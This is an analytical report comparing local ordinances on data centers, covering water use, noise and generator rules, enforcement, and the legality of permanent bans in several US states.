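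Stormwater could supply a little of the water needed for cooling. The Georgia Virtue reported that Statesboro's final draft allowed developers to retain stormwater on site, although the ordinance does not mention using it for cooling. With about 47 inches of rain a year, a 134,000-square-foot roof would collect an average of around 11,000 gallons a day, which a large evaporative system could use in an hour or two.

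### Proof of water supply and limits on wells

All three texts require studies of water use, but none sets a maximum number of gallons.

| | Statesboro (adopted) | DeKalb, January draft (rejected) | Williamstown (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Must connect to public water and sewer | Total requirement and possible alternative sources | Public system or private well |
| Proof of supply | Average and peak use, by month | Plan showing no significant strain on the county's supply | Written approval from the water utility |
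| Wells and groundwater | Guidelines to avoid harm | No separate rule on wells | Study of private wells within one mile |
| Drought | No specific rule | Monitoring and measures to reduce use | No specific rule |
| Wastewater | Plan for reuse and disposal | Disclosure of any discharge from the cooling loop | Study of effects on groundwater and surface water |

DeKalb's draft addressed drought because DeKalb depends on a single water source. It also covered wastewater from closed-loop cooling systems. Operators add chemicals to the water in these systems to prevent corrosion and bacterial growth, so even a system that uses little water can produce wastewater that needs treatment when they drain it. The draft would have required the developer to disclose any request for a permit to discharge this wastewater.

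Statesboro requires data centers to connect to public water, which lets the city meter and manage that supply. The requirement does not expressly prohibit a private well as a second source. The developer's plan must include guidelines to avoid harming groundwater, but a clear rule against using wells for cooling would be easier to enforce.

Williamstown's draft would require much more information about wells. A qualified geologist would have to prepare the water plan, map every private well within a mile, and estimate how pumping would affect the amount and quality of their water. The draft does not specify what happens if the study predicts that a neighbor's well will run dry. The Saline Township settlement is better for neighbors in that respect because it promises repairs.

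The township could not simply add a strict limit on pumping. Michigan's Natural Resources and Environmental Protection Act generally bars local governments from regulating withdrawals that average more than 100,000 gallons a day over 30 days and leaves that regulation to the state. A Michigan township has a better chance of defending a rule on which cooling systems a building may use, because such a rule resembles an ordinary land-use standard. Georgia requires a state permit for withdrawals above 100,000 gallons a day.

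### Roswell's water estimate

Roswell's planning staff estimated that a 20 MW data center would use 24,000 gallons of water an hour. They multiplied 20,000 kilowatts by 1.2 gallons per kilowatt-hour (kWh), a figure from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report. The arithmetic is correct, but the 1.2-gallon figure is for water used to generate the electricity, mostly at power plants far from the data center.

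The laboratory's 2024 report on data center energy use estimates this indirect water use at 4.52 liters, or 1.2 gallons, per kWh. It estimates that data centers directly used about 66 billion liters of water in 2023 and consumed 176 billion kWh of electricity, which is 0.375 liters, or about 0.1 gallons, per kWh. Roswell's estimate should have used this direct figure, which reduces it to about 2,000 gallons an hour.

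The heat absorbed by evaporation provides another check. Evaporating a gallon of water absorbs about 2.5 kWh, so a data center that removed all its heat this way would use about 0.4 gallons per kWh. Draining some water from its cooling towers to prevent mineral buildup would add to this, but the total would normally still be far below 1.2 gallons.

| Basis for a 20 MW data center at full load | Gallons per kWh | Gallons per hour | Gallons per day |
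|---|---|---|---|
| Roswell's figure, which measures water for power generation | 1.2 | 24,000 | 576,000 |
| All heat removed by evaporation, before draining | 0.4 | 8,000 | 192,000 |
| Average direct use in 2023 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 48,000 |

By Roswell's method, a 20 MW building would use more water per day than the 550,000 gallons DeKalb's staff report gives for a hyperscale data center. For the 1,400 MW site in Saline Township, the method would predict about 40 million gallons a day, but the reported figure is 10,000 to 20,000 gallons.

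This error could make a water rule too strict or too lenient. If Roswell compared 576,000 gallons a day with its spare capacity, it might reject a project that its system could easily serve, or require unnecessary pipes and pumps. The developer would then have a strong argument that the city had based its decision on a mistake. But if the city used 1.2 gallons per kWh as a *limit* on direct use, the rule would be so lenient that even a data center cooled entirely by evaporation would comply.

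The national average for water use is also an unsafe basis for a limit, because it combines data centers that use almost no water with others that use a great deal. Evaporative systems need the most water in hot weather, and a city has to know whether its pipes and treatment plant can meet demand on the hottest day. The peak figure that Statesboro requires is therefore more useful than the average.

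A closed-loop rule can increase the water used at power plants. Suppose dry cooling adds 10 percent to the electricity use of the 20 MW data center. At 1.2 gallons per kWh, generating the extra power would take about 58,000 gallons a day. If the building would otherwise have used 192,000 gallons a day for evaporative cooling, dry cooling saves about 134,000 gallons a day overall. If it would have used only 48,000, total water use rises by about 10,000 gallons a day.

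The power plant that supplies a data center may draw from another river, so Roswell could reasonably put protecting its own drinking water ahead of reducing total water use. The city's zoning code cannot control how much water a distant plant uses, and officials should not count that water as demand on the city's system.

### Should a code name permitted or forbidden cooling systems?

The data center industry would prefer codes to name the cooling systems they forbid and let developers choose among the rest. A good argument for this is that cooling technology changes quickly, so a list of permitted systems can exclude a better one that nobody had heard of when the council voted. The closed-loop rule in DeKalb's January draft, for example, would have prohibited free cooling, and the county had to add a second route to approval months later.

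A list of forbidden systems has the opposite weakness, because it allows anything the council fails to mention. If a code bans "evaporative cooling towers," a developer might propose a dry system that sprays water on its coils during hot weather. It would use less water over the year than a tower, but its heaviest use could come during a drought. The council would have to amend the code to stop the next project like it.

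The industry is right to object to closed lists of permitted technology. A limit on water use would solve the problem better than a list of forbidden systems. A city could cap both gallons per kWh and gallons used on the peak day, and let the developer decide how to comply. DeKalb's draft came close by requiring developers to disclose a target for water usage effectiveness, the industry's measure of water used per unit of computing energy, but it did not set the target or require developers to meet it.

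For the 20 MW building, a limit of 0.05 gallons per kWh would allow 24,000 gallons a day at full load, half the average direct use in 2023. A dry system should meet the limit easily, while a fully evaporative one would use about eight times as much water as allowed. The city could write the limit into the permit and check it each month against the water and electric meters. It would need a separate meter on any private well and the developer's agreement to share electricity readings.

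## What do the ordinances require on noise and backup generators?

A data center's noise is harder for a city to check than its water use, which can be metered, because the noise level at a neighbor's house changes with the weather, the season and nearby traffic. Most cities already have a noise code, but these codes usually target sounds that stop after a few hours, such as parties and construction, while a data center's cooling fans can run every night for years.

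Roswell's existing code penalizes sound reaching homes only when it exceeds 70 dBA (decibels weighted to match human hearing), or 60 dBA at night. Typical complaints about data centers involve levels of 40 to 59 dBA, according to the city's planning staff, so a data center could keep its neighbors awake without violating the code.

Staff proposed a limit of about 50 dBA, which would prohibit roughly the louder half of the range. A steady 45 dBA could still bother people on a quiet street, though few would notice it beside a highway.

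### How do decibels work?

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so a data center that just meets Roswell's night limit of 60 dBA would have to cut its sound energy by 90 percent to meet a limit of 50 dBA. Most people would describe the result as about half as loud.

Two equally loud machines together are 3 decibels louder than one, and ten are 10 decibels louder. If one cooling unit produces 40 dBA at a house, ten produce 50 and twenty produce 53. A sound study that covers only a project's first phase can miss a later violation, because doubling the equipment could raise a site's noise level from 49 to 52 dBA.

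Outdoors, sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A machine that produces 60 dBA at 100 feet produces about 54 at 200 feet and 48 at 400. By this rule, a machine at Williamstown's proposed 300-foot setback would be 12 decibels quieter at the property line than the same machine at Statesboro's 75 feet. Sound from a long row of machines fades more slowly close up, and on calm, clear nights warm air above the ground can bend sound back down and carry it farther.

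A reading in dBA can also understate a low hum. The dBA scale subtracts about 26 decibels from a 63-hertz tone because human ears are less sensitive to low pitches, so a 70-decibel hum at that pitch registers as only 44 dBA. But walls and windows block low sounds poorly, so the hum may be most of what someone hears in bed. Some of the nuisance near Loudoun County's data centers comes from sound too low to hear, which barely affects a dBA reading.

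C-weighting, another standard setting on sound meters, subtracts less than one decibel from the same tone, so the meter would show about 69. The last version of the rules that DeKalb County rejected in June 2026 would have required measurements in both A- and C-weighting. The C-weighted measurements would have been most useful if the rules also set a C-weighted limit, because a high reading is a violation only if it exceeds a limit.

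### How strict are the limits?

The limits differ by more than 20 decibels for a hum that stays the same all day and night.

| Text | Written limit | Loudest steady hum allowed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Roswell, existing noise code | 70 dBA; 60 at night | 60 dBA |
| Roswell, staff proposal | About 50 dBA | About 50 dBA |
| DeKalb, January draft (rejected) | 65 decibels; 55 at night | 55 decibels |
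| Saline Township, consent judgment (in force) | 55 decibels | 55 decibels |
| Rush County, Indiana (adoption unclear) | 60 dBA; 45 at night | 45 dBA |
| Williamstown (draft) | 45 dBA Lden | 38 or 39 dBA |

Statesboro's adopted ordinance also limits noise, according to The Georgia Virtue, as do the guidelines that WSB Radio reported Coweta County had approved.

Roswell's code limits the sound that reaches homes. The other four local texts in the table set their limits at the data center's property line, which also protects neighbors' yards and vacant land where somebody may build later. Rush County (2026) allows 15 decibels less at night, starting at 10 p.m. A data center that runs around the clock would have to design its cooling for the night limit and would gain little from the higher daytime one.

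Williamstown Township's limit of 45 Lden is the strictest in the table, even though Rush County's night limit is also 45. Lden is a 24-hour average that adds 5 decibels to evening sound and 10 to night sound. These additions raise the average for a constant hum by more than 6 decibels, so the hum itself can be no louder than 38 or 39 dBA. A cooling yard that produces 60 dBA at 100 feet would produce about 50 at 300 feet. The developer would have to remove another 12 decibels with quieter fans, barriers or more distance.

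A large data center may be able to meet that limit, but the township should check before adopting it. If none could meet it on any available site, a developer could argue that the noise rules amount to a ban and are therefore exclusionary zoning.

A limit based on an average can also allow short, loud sounds. A generator test at 58 dBA for one hour on a weekday afternoon averages about 44 dBA over the day, so it could pass if the site were otherwise almost silent. The draft calls its limit a "maximum sound pressure level," though an average is not a maximum, and it doesn't specify the averaging period. European regulators, who use Lden widely, normally average it over a year. A separate cap on the loudest few minutes would be easier for residents to understand and for an inspector to check.

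DeKalb County's January draft set its limits in "decibels" without specifying a weighting. An unweighted meter would show the 63-hertz hum at 70 decibels, above both limits, while an A-weighted meter would show 44, well below them. Developers would surely argue for dBA, which is the convention. The draft's stated purpose was to ensure "no discernible impact on adjacent properties," but in most neighborhoods people would easily hear 65 dBA at a property line.

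### Sound studies before approval

Williamstown's draft requires developers of large data centers to submit a computer model of sound and vibration showing that the project will comply. A qualified acoustician or sound engineer must prepare the model. Noise problems are cheapest to fix before construction, when a developer can still move the cooling yard or order different fans.

The draft also bans ground vibration that a person could notice beyond the property line and requires vibration-dampening mounts under ground-level machinery. These rules would cover some low-frequency problems that a dBA limit misses, but only those that travel through the ground.

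DeKalb's draft would have required developers to measure the background noise and propose ways to stay within the limits. That measurement makes later disputes easier to settle, because the operator cannot simply blame traffic on the road. But developers would have assessed noise 500 feet beyond the property line, while the limits applied at the line. If the machinery stood 100 feet inside the line, a sound of 65 decibels at the line would fall to about 49 at the assessment point. A study could therefore report a low level for a data center that exceeded the night limit by 10 decibels.

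### What rules apply to backup generators?

Backup generators are usually silent, but operators have to run them regularly to make sure they will start in a power failure. DeKalb's staff wrote that an 80,000-square-foot data center drawing 12 MW may need four diesel generators of 2.5 MW each. Four would supply only 10 MW, so it would need at least five. A 20 MW data center would need eight, plus any spares. Eight generators running together are 9 decibels louder than one.

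| | DeKalb, January draft (rejected) | Williamstown (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing times | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, except holidays |
| Cap on testing | 10 hours a month | None |
| Longest continuous run | 72 hours | None |
| Enclosure | Full enclosure within a sound wall | A ventilated building, or possibly the interior of the site |
| Emissions | At least the federal Tier 4 standard | No separate standard |
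| Records | Testing log in an annual report | No testing log |

DeKalb's monthly cap of 10 hours of generator testing is ambiguous. If it covers the whole site, an operator with eight generators could run each one alone for 75 minutes a month. If it applies to each generator, neighbors could hear testing for 80 hours a month. The draft also allowed weekend tests, which Williamstown's would not allow.

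The 72-hour limit could cause trouble after a hurricane or an ice storm, when power may be out for a week. The draft allowed no exception for a data center that served a hospital or an emergency call center. Operators might also have easily evaded the limit by briefly shutting down and restarting each generator. An annual cap on hours, with an exception for declared emergencies, would limit pollution more reliably.

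Neither draft exempts generators from its decibel limits during power failures. An operator would have to make the generators quiet enough to meet the nighttime limit with all of them running, or accept a violation during every long blackout. A higher limit for real outages, but not for tests, would be more practical.

Tier 4 is the strictest federal emission standard for diesel generators, and engines normally need filters and catalysts to meet it. Federal rules have long allowed emergency generators to meet looser standards, so DeKalb's requirement would have cut pollution substantially. But county staff made a serious error in arguing for it. They wrote that each unregulated generator can emit more than 25,000 pounds of toxic emissions an hour. A 2.5 MW generator burns roughly 175 gallons of diesel an hour, or about 1,200 pounds. This produces around 4,000 pounds of carbon dioxide and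 a small fraction of that amount in pollutants that directly harm people's lungs.

Neither draft expressly requires operators to disclose how much their generators emit. DeKalb's log would have let the county estimate emissions if the log recorded engine hours and ratings. Williamstown could require a similar log at almost no cost to the operator.

### Fuel and batteries

Williamstown's draft allows each data center building one above-ground fuel tank of up to 20,000 gallons. The tank must be at least 100 feet from any well and have an alarm to prevent overfilling, along with either double walls or a basin that can hold all its fuel. These are sensible protections in a township where people rely on private wells.

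The limit of one tank may be too strict. A 20 MW data center on generator power would burn about 1,400 gallons of fuel an hour and empty the tank in roughly 14 hours. It would need about 100,000 gallons to run for three days. Trucks could deliver more fuel, but deliveries are least dependable in the storms that cause long outages. Many generators also have a tank built into the base, and the draft would apparently prohibit these tanks if a building had more than one generator.

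Batteries keep the servers running for the seconds or minutes before the generators take over. Lithium-ion batteries can overheat in a chain reaction that spreads from cell to cell, and firefighters may have to keep cooling them long after the flames are out. Roswell's staff proposed fire rules for batteries. Williamstown's draft requires large data centers with batteries to comply with NFPA 855, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for installing energy storage.

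The local emergency service would review the plans, and the developer would have to pay for any special training or equipment. This addresses a concern like Jennifer Zink's in Saline Township that the fire department was not ready for such a project. The operator must also tell the township supervisor about a fire, fuel leak or other serious event within 24 hours. That is too slow for a leak near drinking-water wells, and the township should require an immediate call.

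### Can a town enforce the limits after a data center opens?

There is little evidence from operating sites, but it suggests that sound studies alone don't settle complaints. Notes from a Prince William County (2024) advisory group show that Amazon was about to finish its fourth sound study there in November 2024. Residents were still concerned about delays to a new noise ordinance, and one member of the group asked to see the noise measurements. A town could make such requests unnecessary by requiring operators to publish their measurements.

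The notes also contrast the noise near a data center on Tanner Way with a CloudHQ site, where members who had toured it reported quieter equipment and no complaints from the side of a neighborhood 600 feet away. The comparison is anecdotal and includes no decibel readings, but it is plausible because distance and equipment both affect how much noise neighbors hear. Once the building is up, the operator can change only the equipment.

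A noise limit in new zoning standards generally does not apply to a data center already operating lawfully, whereas a limit in a noise code can apply to everyone. Lowering the limit in a general noise code would cover existing data centers, but it would also restrict restaurants, workshops and lawn equipment unless the council wrote a separate rule for continuous mechanical noise.

Williamstown's draft has the most detailed testing rules. A third-party professional, approved by both the township and the developer, must measure the sound under national standards, with a person present for some of the measurements. An observer can identify noise from a passing truck that could otherwise be attributed to the data center. The operator must commission a survey after 12 months of operation and every year after that.

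The opening date determines the season of every annual survey. A data center that opens in January would be surveyed each January, when its cooling fans may be running slowly. Neighbors would also wait a year for the first result. The township could fix both problems by requiring one test within a few weeks of opening and another on a hot summer night.

DeKalb's draft made the owner or operator responsible for showing compliance and required an annual report, but it did not specify who should measure the noise after a data center opened. An operator could perhaps have met the requirement with its own readings.

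Penalties are the weakest part of Williamstown's draft. The maximum fine is $100 for each day of violation, or $36,500 a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 20 MW data center spends $100 on electricity in less than four minutes, so paying the fine would be far cheaper than replacing noisy fans. The township would have a better remedy in court, because Michigan's Zoning Enabling Act treats a zoning violation as a nuisance that a judge must order the owner to end. The township would need good noise measurements to win such an order.

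Residents could start the process through the complaint program the draft requires each operator to set up. Complaints go to the township supervisor, who forwards them to the data center's representative and follows the case. But anyone who complains must agree to let the company's representatives onto their property to investigate. A visit may help the representatives find the source of a hum, but the requirement could also discourage complaints from people who do not trust the company. Letting an independent tester visit instead would solve this.

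Neighbors can also sue the operator themselves, even if the township won't act, but they usually have to pay for their own lawyer and sound expert. Material in a board packet from Howell Township, Michigan, mentions a school in the state that sued a cryptocurrency mine across the street, alleging that constant noise disrupted teaching.

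## Can a city end the pause with a permanent ban?

Some local governments have banned data centers permanently, though far fewer than have paused them. By August 2026, the National League of Cities had found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or a ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). In September its tracker listed only a dozen permanent bans enacted that year, as Niemeyer reported in *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center* (2026). A permanent ban has no end date, but the council or county board that adopted it can usually repeal it.

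No court appears to have decided whether a permanent data center ban is lawful. The answer probably depends on the state, and often on whether a city or a county adopted the ban.

### Where officials have adopted bans

San Marcos, Texas, south of Austin, adopted its ban without a moratorium. In February 2026 the city council refused to annex land for a 200-acre data center after residents warned that it could use more than 25 million gallons of water a year. On April 21 the council added data centers to its table of uses and restricted them to heavy industrial districts, Community Impact reported. A motion to prohibit them everywhere failed 3-4 that day. Council member Lorenzo Gonzalez, who had voted no, later asked his colleagues to reconsider, and the council passed the ban 4-3 on June 16.

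The San Marcos council defined data centers in order to ban them, as JP Morrell had proposed in New Orleans. Nobody had proposed a data center inside the city, according to *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers* (Ma, 2026). Developers had proposed at least two in the surrounding unincorporated parts of Hays County, where the ban does not apply.

Woodford County, Kentucky, known for its horse farms, also had no data center proposal. Its governing body, the fiscal court, voted unanimously on September 8 to ban data centers, landfills and large battery storage systems. James Kay, the county's elected chief executive, told Niemeyer that the court chose a ban over a moratorium because residents universally opposed data centers. He also worried that developers would look for loopholes in any regulations.

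It is unclear whether the Woodford County ban covers the county's cities. In June the fiscal court ordered a draft covering only unincorporated areas, according to WEKU's *Woodford County takes steps to prohibit data center development* (2026). LEX 18 described the result as a countywide ban that the county had worked out with the city councils of Versailles and Midway. Versailles had adopted its own moratorium in July. If the county's ordinance stops at the city limits, each city needs its own ban, or a developer could ask a city to annex a site. Mercer County already faced that possibility. The one-year moratorium its officials adopted in August would not apply to land that the small city of Burgin was considering annexing, WKMS's *A Kentucky county passes a data center moratorium* (2026) reported.

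Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, went from a pause to a ban. A developer had proposed a 247,000-square-foot data center less than 500 feet from the nearest home. The city council adopted a moratorium in January 2026, and the developer threatened to sue but withdrew its application in April, according to Techstrong IT's *California city enacts nation's first permanent data center ban*. The council also banned data centers by ordinance. Voters then approved Measure NDC by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

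The measure put the ban in Monterey Park's general plan, and only another public vote can remove it. *Governing* called the city the first in the country to ban data centers by public vote. The Monterey Park City Council had also prepared for a challenge under California's environmental review law by finding, in *Resolution No. 2026-R6* (2026), that the proposition would have no environmental effects beyond those the city had already studied for its land-use plan.

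No Georgia city is confirmed to have banned all data centers. Statesboro prohibits only hyperscale ones, and the outcome in Roswell is unclear. Gilmer County, in north Georgia, banned cryptocurrency and data mining in 2024 and added data centers in 2025. Ellijay, a city in the county, adopted rules on data center noise, heat, power and safety in July 2026. The Times-Courier's *New rules regulate data center operation within city limits* reported that these rules would take effect only if Georgia made full bans illegal. Other places with bans could do the same, because a community that loses its ban and has no other rules would have a zoning gap again.

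| Place | Ban adopted | Moratorium first? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Marcos, Texas | June 16, 2026 | No | Data centers in every city zoning district |
| Woodford County, Kentucky | September 8, 2026 | Not by the county | Data centers, landfills and large battery storage; reach inside cities unclear |
| Monterey Park, California | 2026, by ordinance and then by public vote | Yes | Data centers citywide |
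| Gilmer County, Georgia | 2025 | Unclear | Data centers, data mining and cryptocurrency mining |

### Coweta County's vote in January 2027

Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, had already rewritten its zoning code during a long moratorium. On April 7, 2026, its commissioners narrowly voted to rezone about 830 acres from rural conservation to industrial for Project Sail, a $17 billion data center campus. On January 12, 2027, voters will decide whether to reverse that rezoning and also prohibit data centers. The ballot combines the two in a single question, so a resident who opposes Project Sail but would accept a small data center in an industrial park cannot vote to reverse the rezoning without also voting for the ban.

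Residents forced the vote under a provision of Georgia's constitution that lets them petition to overturn county decisions. In a county of Coweta's size, they needed signatures from 10 percent of registered voters, or 10,971. White-Stevens (2026) reports in *Will Coweta Outlaw All Data Centers?* that election officials had certified 11,065 by November 20, 94 more than necessary, and still had others to check.

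The developer, Atlas Development, objected to the petition. Probate Judge Carrie Markham dismissed the objection on November 23 because a 2023 Georgia Supreme Court decision gives outside parties no standing to object at that stage. That decision, *Camden County v. Sweatt, et al* (Justia), concerned a referendum on a county's purchase of land for a rocket launch site. A more relevant precedent comes from McIntosh County, where residents petitioned for a vote on zoning changes in a historic Gullah Geechee community. GPB's *McIntosh votes on zoning* (2026) reported that the court sided with them in September 2025.

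The two decisions support the residents' right to hold a vote but do not settle whether voters may exclude a lawful use from a whole county. Coweta's commissioners expect legal challenges, according to *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (Hansen, 2026).

The prohibition would cover unincorporated land, including industrial districts, and would also apply to cryptocurrency mining. Unlike a moratorium, it would have no end date. Swope (2026), a supporter, nevertheless denies in *Letter to the Editor* that it would ban data centers forever and describes it as extending the pause that commissioners have already imposed.

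95.5 WSB's *Special election set for voters to decide on $17 billion Coweta County* (2026) describes the measure as removing the data center provisions from the zoning rules. If the measure only deletes those provisions, data centers would become an unlisted use, which is easier to get around than an express ban.

Project Sail could still go ahead after a "yes" vote if Atlas showed it had a vested right under the April rezoning. It could also lose its zoning after a "no" vote, because residents sued separately on May 5 to void the rezoning. They allege that commissioners violated zoning procedures and ignored environmental concerns, according to The Citizen's *Coweta Residents Sue to Block Project Sail Data Center* (2026).

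### Why Marietta considered lifting its ban

Marietta is the Georgia city in 95.5 WSB's *As Georgia communities restrict data centers, one city considers lifting its ban* (2026), and its "ban" was a temporary moratorium. Before its November 12 meeting, the city council had a proposal to end the moratorium, limit data centers to heavily industrial areas and require a special permit for each one.

Mayor Steve Tumlin said the rules would keep data centers away from homes, schools and churches. He also said the city's utility could not supply a project above 20 MW, which put the huge campuses that had alarmed other communities "really off the table." The city had approved Prime Storage's 18 MW data center earlier in the year. The developer's attorney, Chuck Clay, said the city would profit from selling electricity to the data center.

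The council extended the moratorium instead. Tumlin's point about capacity was a reasonable argument for writing rules suited to smaller data centers, but limited capacity can't replace a size limit in the code, because the utility could expand or a developer could propose to generate its own power.

### The legal arguments

Supporters of bans rely mainly on the police power, a government's general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. Robert Paterson, a land-use specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ma that courts could "theoretically" uphold the San Marcos ban if it fits the city's comprehensive plan, which sets long-range policy on growth.

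A shortage of suitable land strengthens the case for a ban. Woodford is Kentucky's 14th smallest county by area, and Kay described its farmland as "finite" and "irreplaceable." The same ordinance also bans landfills, which helps the county show that it is protecting land and not just singling out an unpopular industry. A densely built city could make a similar argument if every possible site were close to homes.

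Federal law does not generally require every town to allow every lawful business. Residents can also use online services without a data center in town, so a local ban deprives them of less than a ban on apartments or clinics would. In 2014 New York's highest court let the town of Dryden use its zoning to prohibit fracking. The decision rested on New York law and does not bind courts elsewhere, but it contradicts a claim by Texas state senator Paul Bettencourt, who opposes the San Marcos ban, that no court has ever upheld a ban on any kind of development.

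The main argument against a total ban is that it excludes a lawful use. Michigan's exclusionary zoning statute makes this a serious risk there if a developer can demonstrate a need for the use. Officials in Griffin, Georgia, accepted this argument in their moratorium resolution. If they were right about Georgia law, the Coweta measure and Gilmer County's ban are vulnerable to legal challenge.

A developer could also call a ban arbitrary because it covers data centers that would do little harm. San Marcos officials were concerned about water and electricity, but their ban would also apply to a small data center that used almost no water. A limit on size or water use would address those concerns more precisely. But courts usually give elected officials wide discretion in zoning, and a city does not normally have to choose the least restrictive rule. It needs a plausible reason, preferably one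 in its records. Protecting farmland is a much better reason than Kay's remark that "we don't want them," which would be a poor one on its own.

A city that adopts a permanent ban also loses its best defense of a moratorium, which is that the restriction will soon end. Landowners would still find a takings claim difficult to win if their land had other valuable uses.

Some cities have tried to get most of a ban's effect with less legal risk. Lockhart, Texas, restricted data centers to the two areas of the city zoned for heavy industry. Council member Taylor Burge also wants special use permits and hopes their "intense filtration" will work like a ban. Kerrville requires developers to disclose their cooling systems and obtain approval for their water supply. Rules like these are easier to defend if a developer can satisfy them. Burge's comment could hurt Lockhart in court if the city rejected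 a project that met every written standard.

### Cities, counties and state law

In Texas, cities have a better chance than counties of defending a ban. San Marcos is one of 352 home rule cities, which can write their own zoning codes. Counties have only the powers the state gives them. When Hays County considered a moratorium in February, Commissioner Walt Smith predicted that "we're gonna get sued, and we're gonna lose," according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* (2026). The county later passed a nonbinding resolution to pause data centers.

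Bettencourt and another legislator argued in a February letter that counties have no power to impose moratoriums, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County rejects citizen pleas for moratorium on data centers*. House Bill 2559, a 2025 law, limits moratoriums by cities, and the legislators wrote that it would have covered counties too if counties could impose them. Hood County was still waiting in August for the state attorney general's opinion on the question, according to Love (2026) in *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign*.

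Bettencourt also argues that House Bill 2559 applies to San Marcos, since the bill caps moratoriums at 180 days and a permanent ban lasts longer. Land-use experts disagree because the city changed its zoning rather than imposing a moratorium. If they are right, Texas limits a temporary pause more strictly than a permanent ban, and a city has some reason to skip the pause.

A greater danger for San Marcos is House Bill 2127, the 2023 statute that critics call the "Death Star" law. It restricts local rules that conflict with state law, but it is unclear which rules it forbids. Even if San Marcos won in court, the legislature could pass a clearer law. In 2015, it passed a law overriding the fracking ban that voters in Denton, Texas, had approved the year before.

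Texas cities may not be able to put a ban to the voters as Monterey Park did. In Taylor, residents collected more than 1,400 signatures for a temporary ban, but the council took no action. Mayor Pro Tem Kelly Cmerek said state law does not let a city change its zoning by popular vote. The residents asked an appeals court to order an election.

Developers in Hood County, Texas, argued in a lawsuit that county officials had missed their deadlines and that the law therefore treated the developers' plans as approved. A district court dismissed the suit, and the developers appealed, according to Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit*. The ruling concerned the county's review process and did not give the county the power to ban data centers.

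Other states have taken clearer positions. A South Dakota law enacted on March 24, 2026, forbids the state to override local ordinances that limit or prohibit data centers with a peak demand of at least 10 MW, Haiar reported in *Data center restrictions signed into South Dakota law* (2026). The law gives local bans unusually strong support, although a landowner could still bring a constitutional claim.

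Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said a law he signed in May preserves local authority "to reject data center development" (Costeines, 2026, *DeSantis Signs Legislation Regulating AI Data Centers, Protections for Ratepayers*). That could mean authority to refuse individual projects but not to ban data centers entirely. In Pennsylvania, an executive order of August 18 requires local approval before the state issues its permits, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). A municipality can therefore stop a project by withholding approval, but the order does not protect a zoning ban from Pennsylvania's courts, which have long been skeptical of excluding lawful businesses entirely.

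West Virginia law prohibits counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way," according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. A local ban there would almost certainly be void, and a moratorium probably would be too.

### Do bans drive investment away?

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said the San Marcos ban signaled that the city was "closed for business." He argued that such measures discourage data center companies and other advanced industries from investing. In November he told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that data centers bring high-paying jobs and property tax revenue, but acknowledged that the industry had to earn more trust from local communities.

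According to KSAT's *San Marcos City Council votes to prohibit data centers citywide* (2026), Gonzalez was at first open to data centers because he wanted economic opportunities for San Marcos, where he said many families lived paycheck to paycheck. He changed his vote because he thought the promised benefits "remained speculative" while many residents' concerns were unresolved. In Woodford County, Kay responded to the economic argument by saying that farming is already the backbone of the local economy and that the ban protects it.

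A ban surely keeps out data center investment, as Diorio says, but his claim about other industries is harder to support. A manufacturer might worry that the council would ban its business next, but it might also welcome a city with spare water and electricity. The Regulatory Review gives an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion of data center development in 2025. Because that figure includes delayed projects, it does not measure how much investment communities permanently lost. It also covers only data centers, so it cannot show whether other industries stayed away.

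Texas Policy Research, which favors limited government, objects more broadly that different rules in every city create uncertainty for companies making multibillion-dollar investments. It argues that the state should provide clear, consistent law. Uniform rules would help developers compare sites, but they could prevent a city with little water from being stricter than one with plenty. State senator Judith Zaffirini, who represents San Marcos, defended the council, saying that local officials best understand their communities' needs and the limits of their infrastructure.
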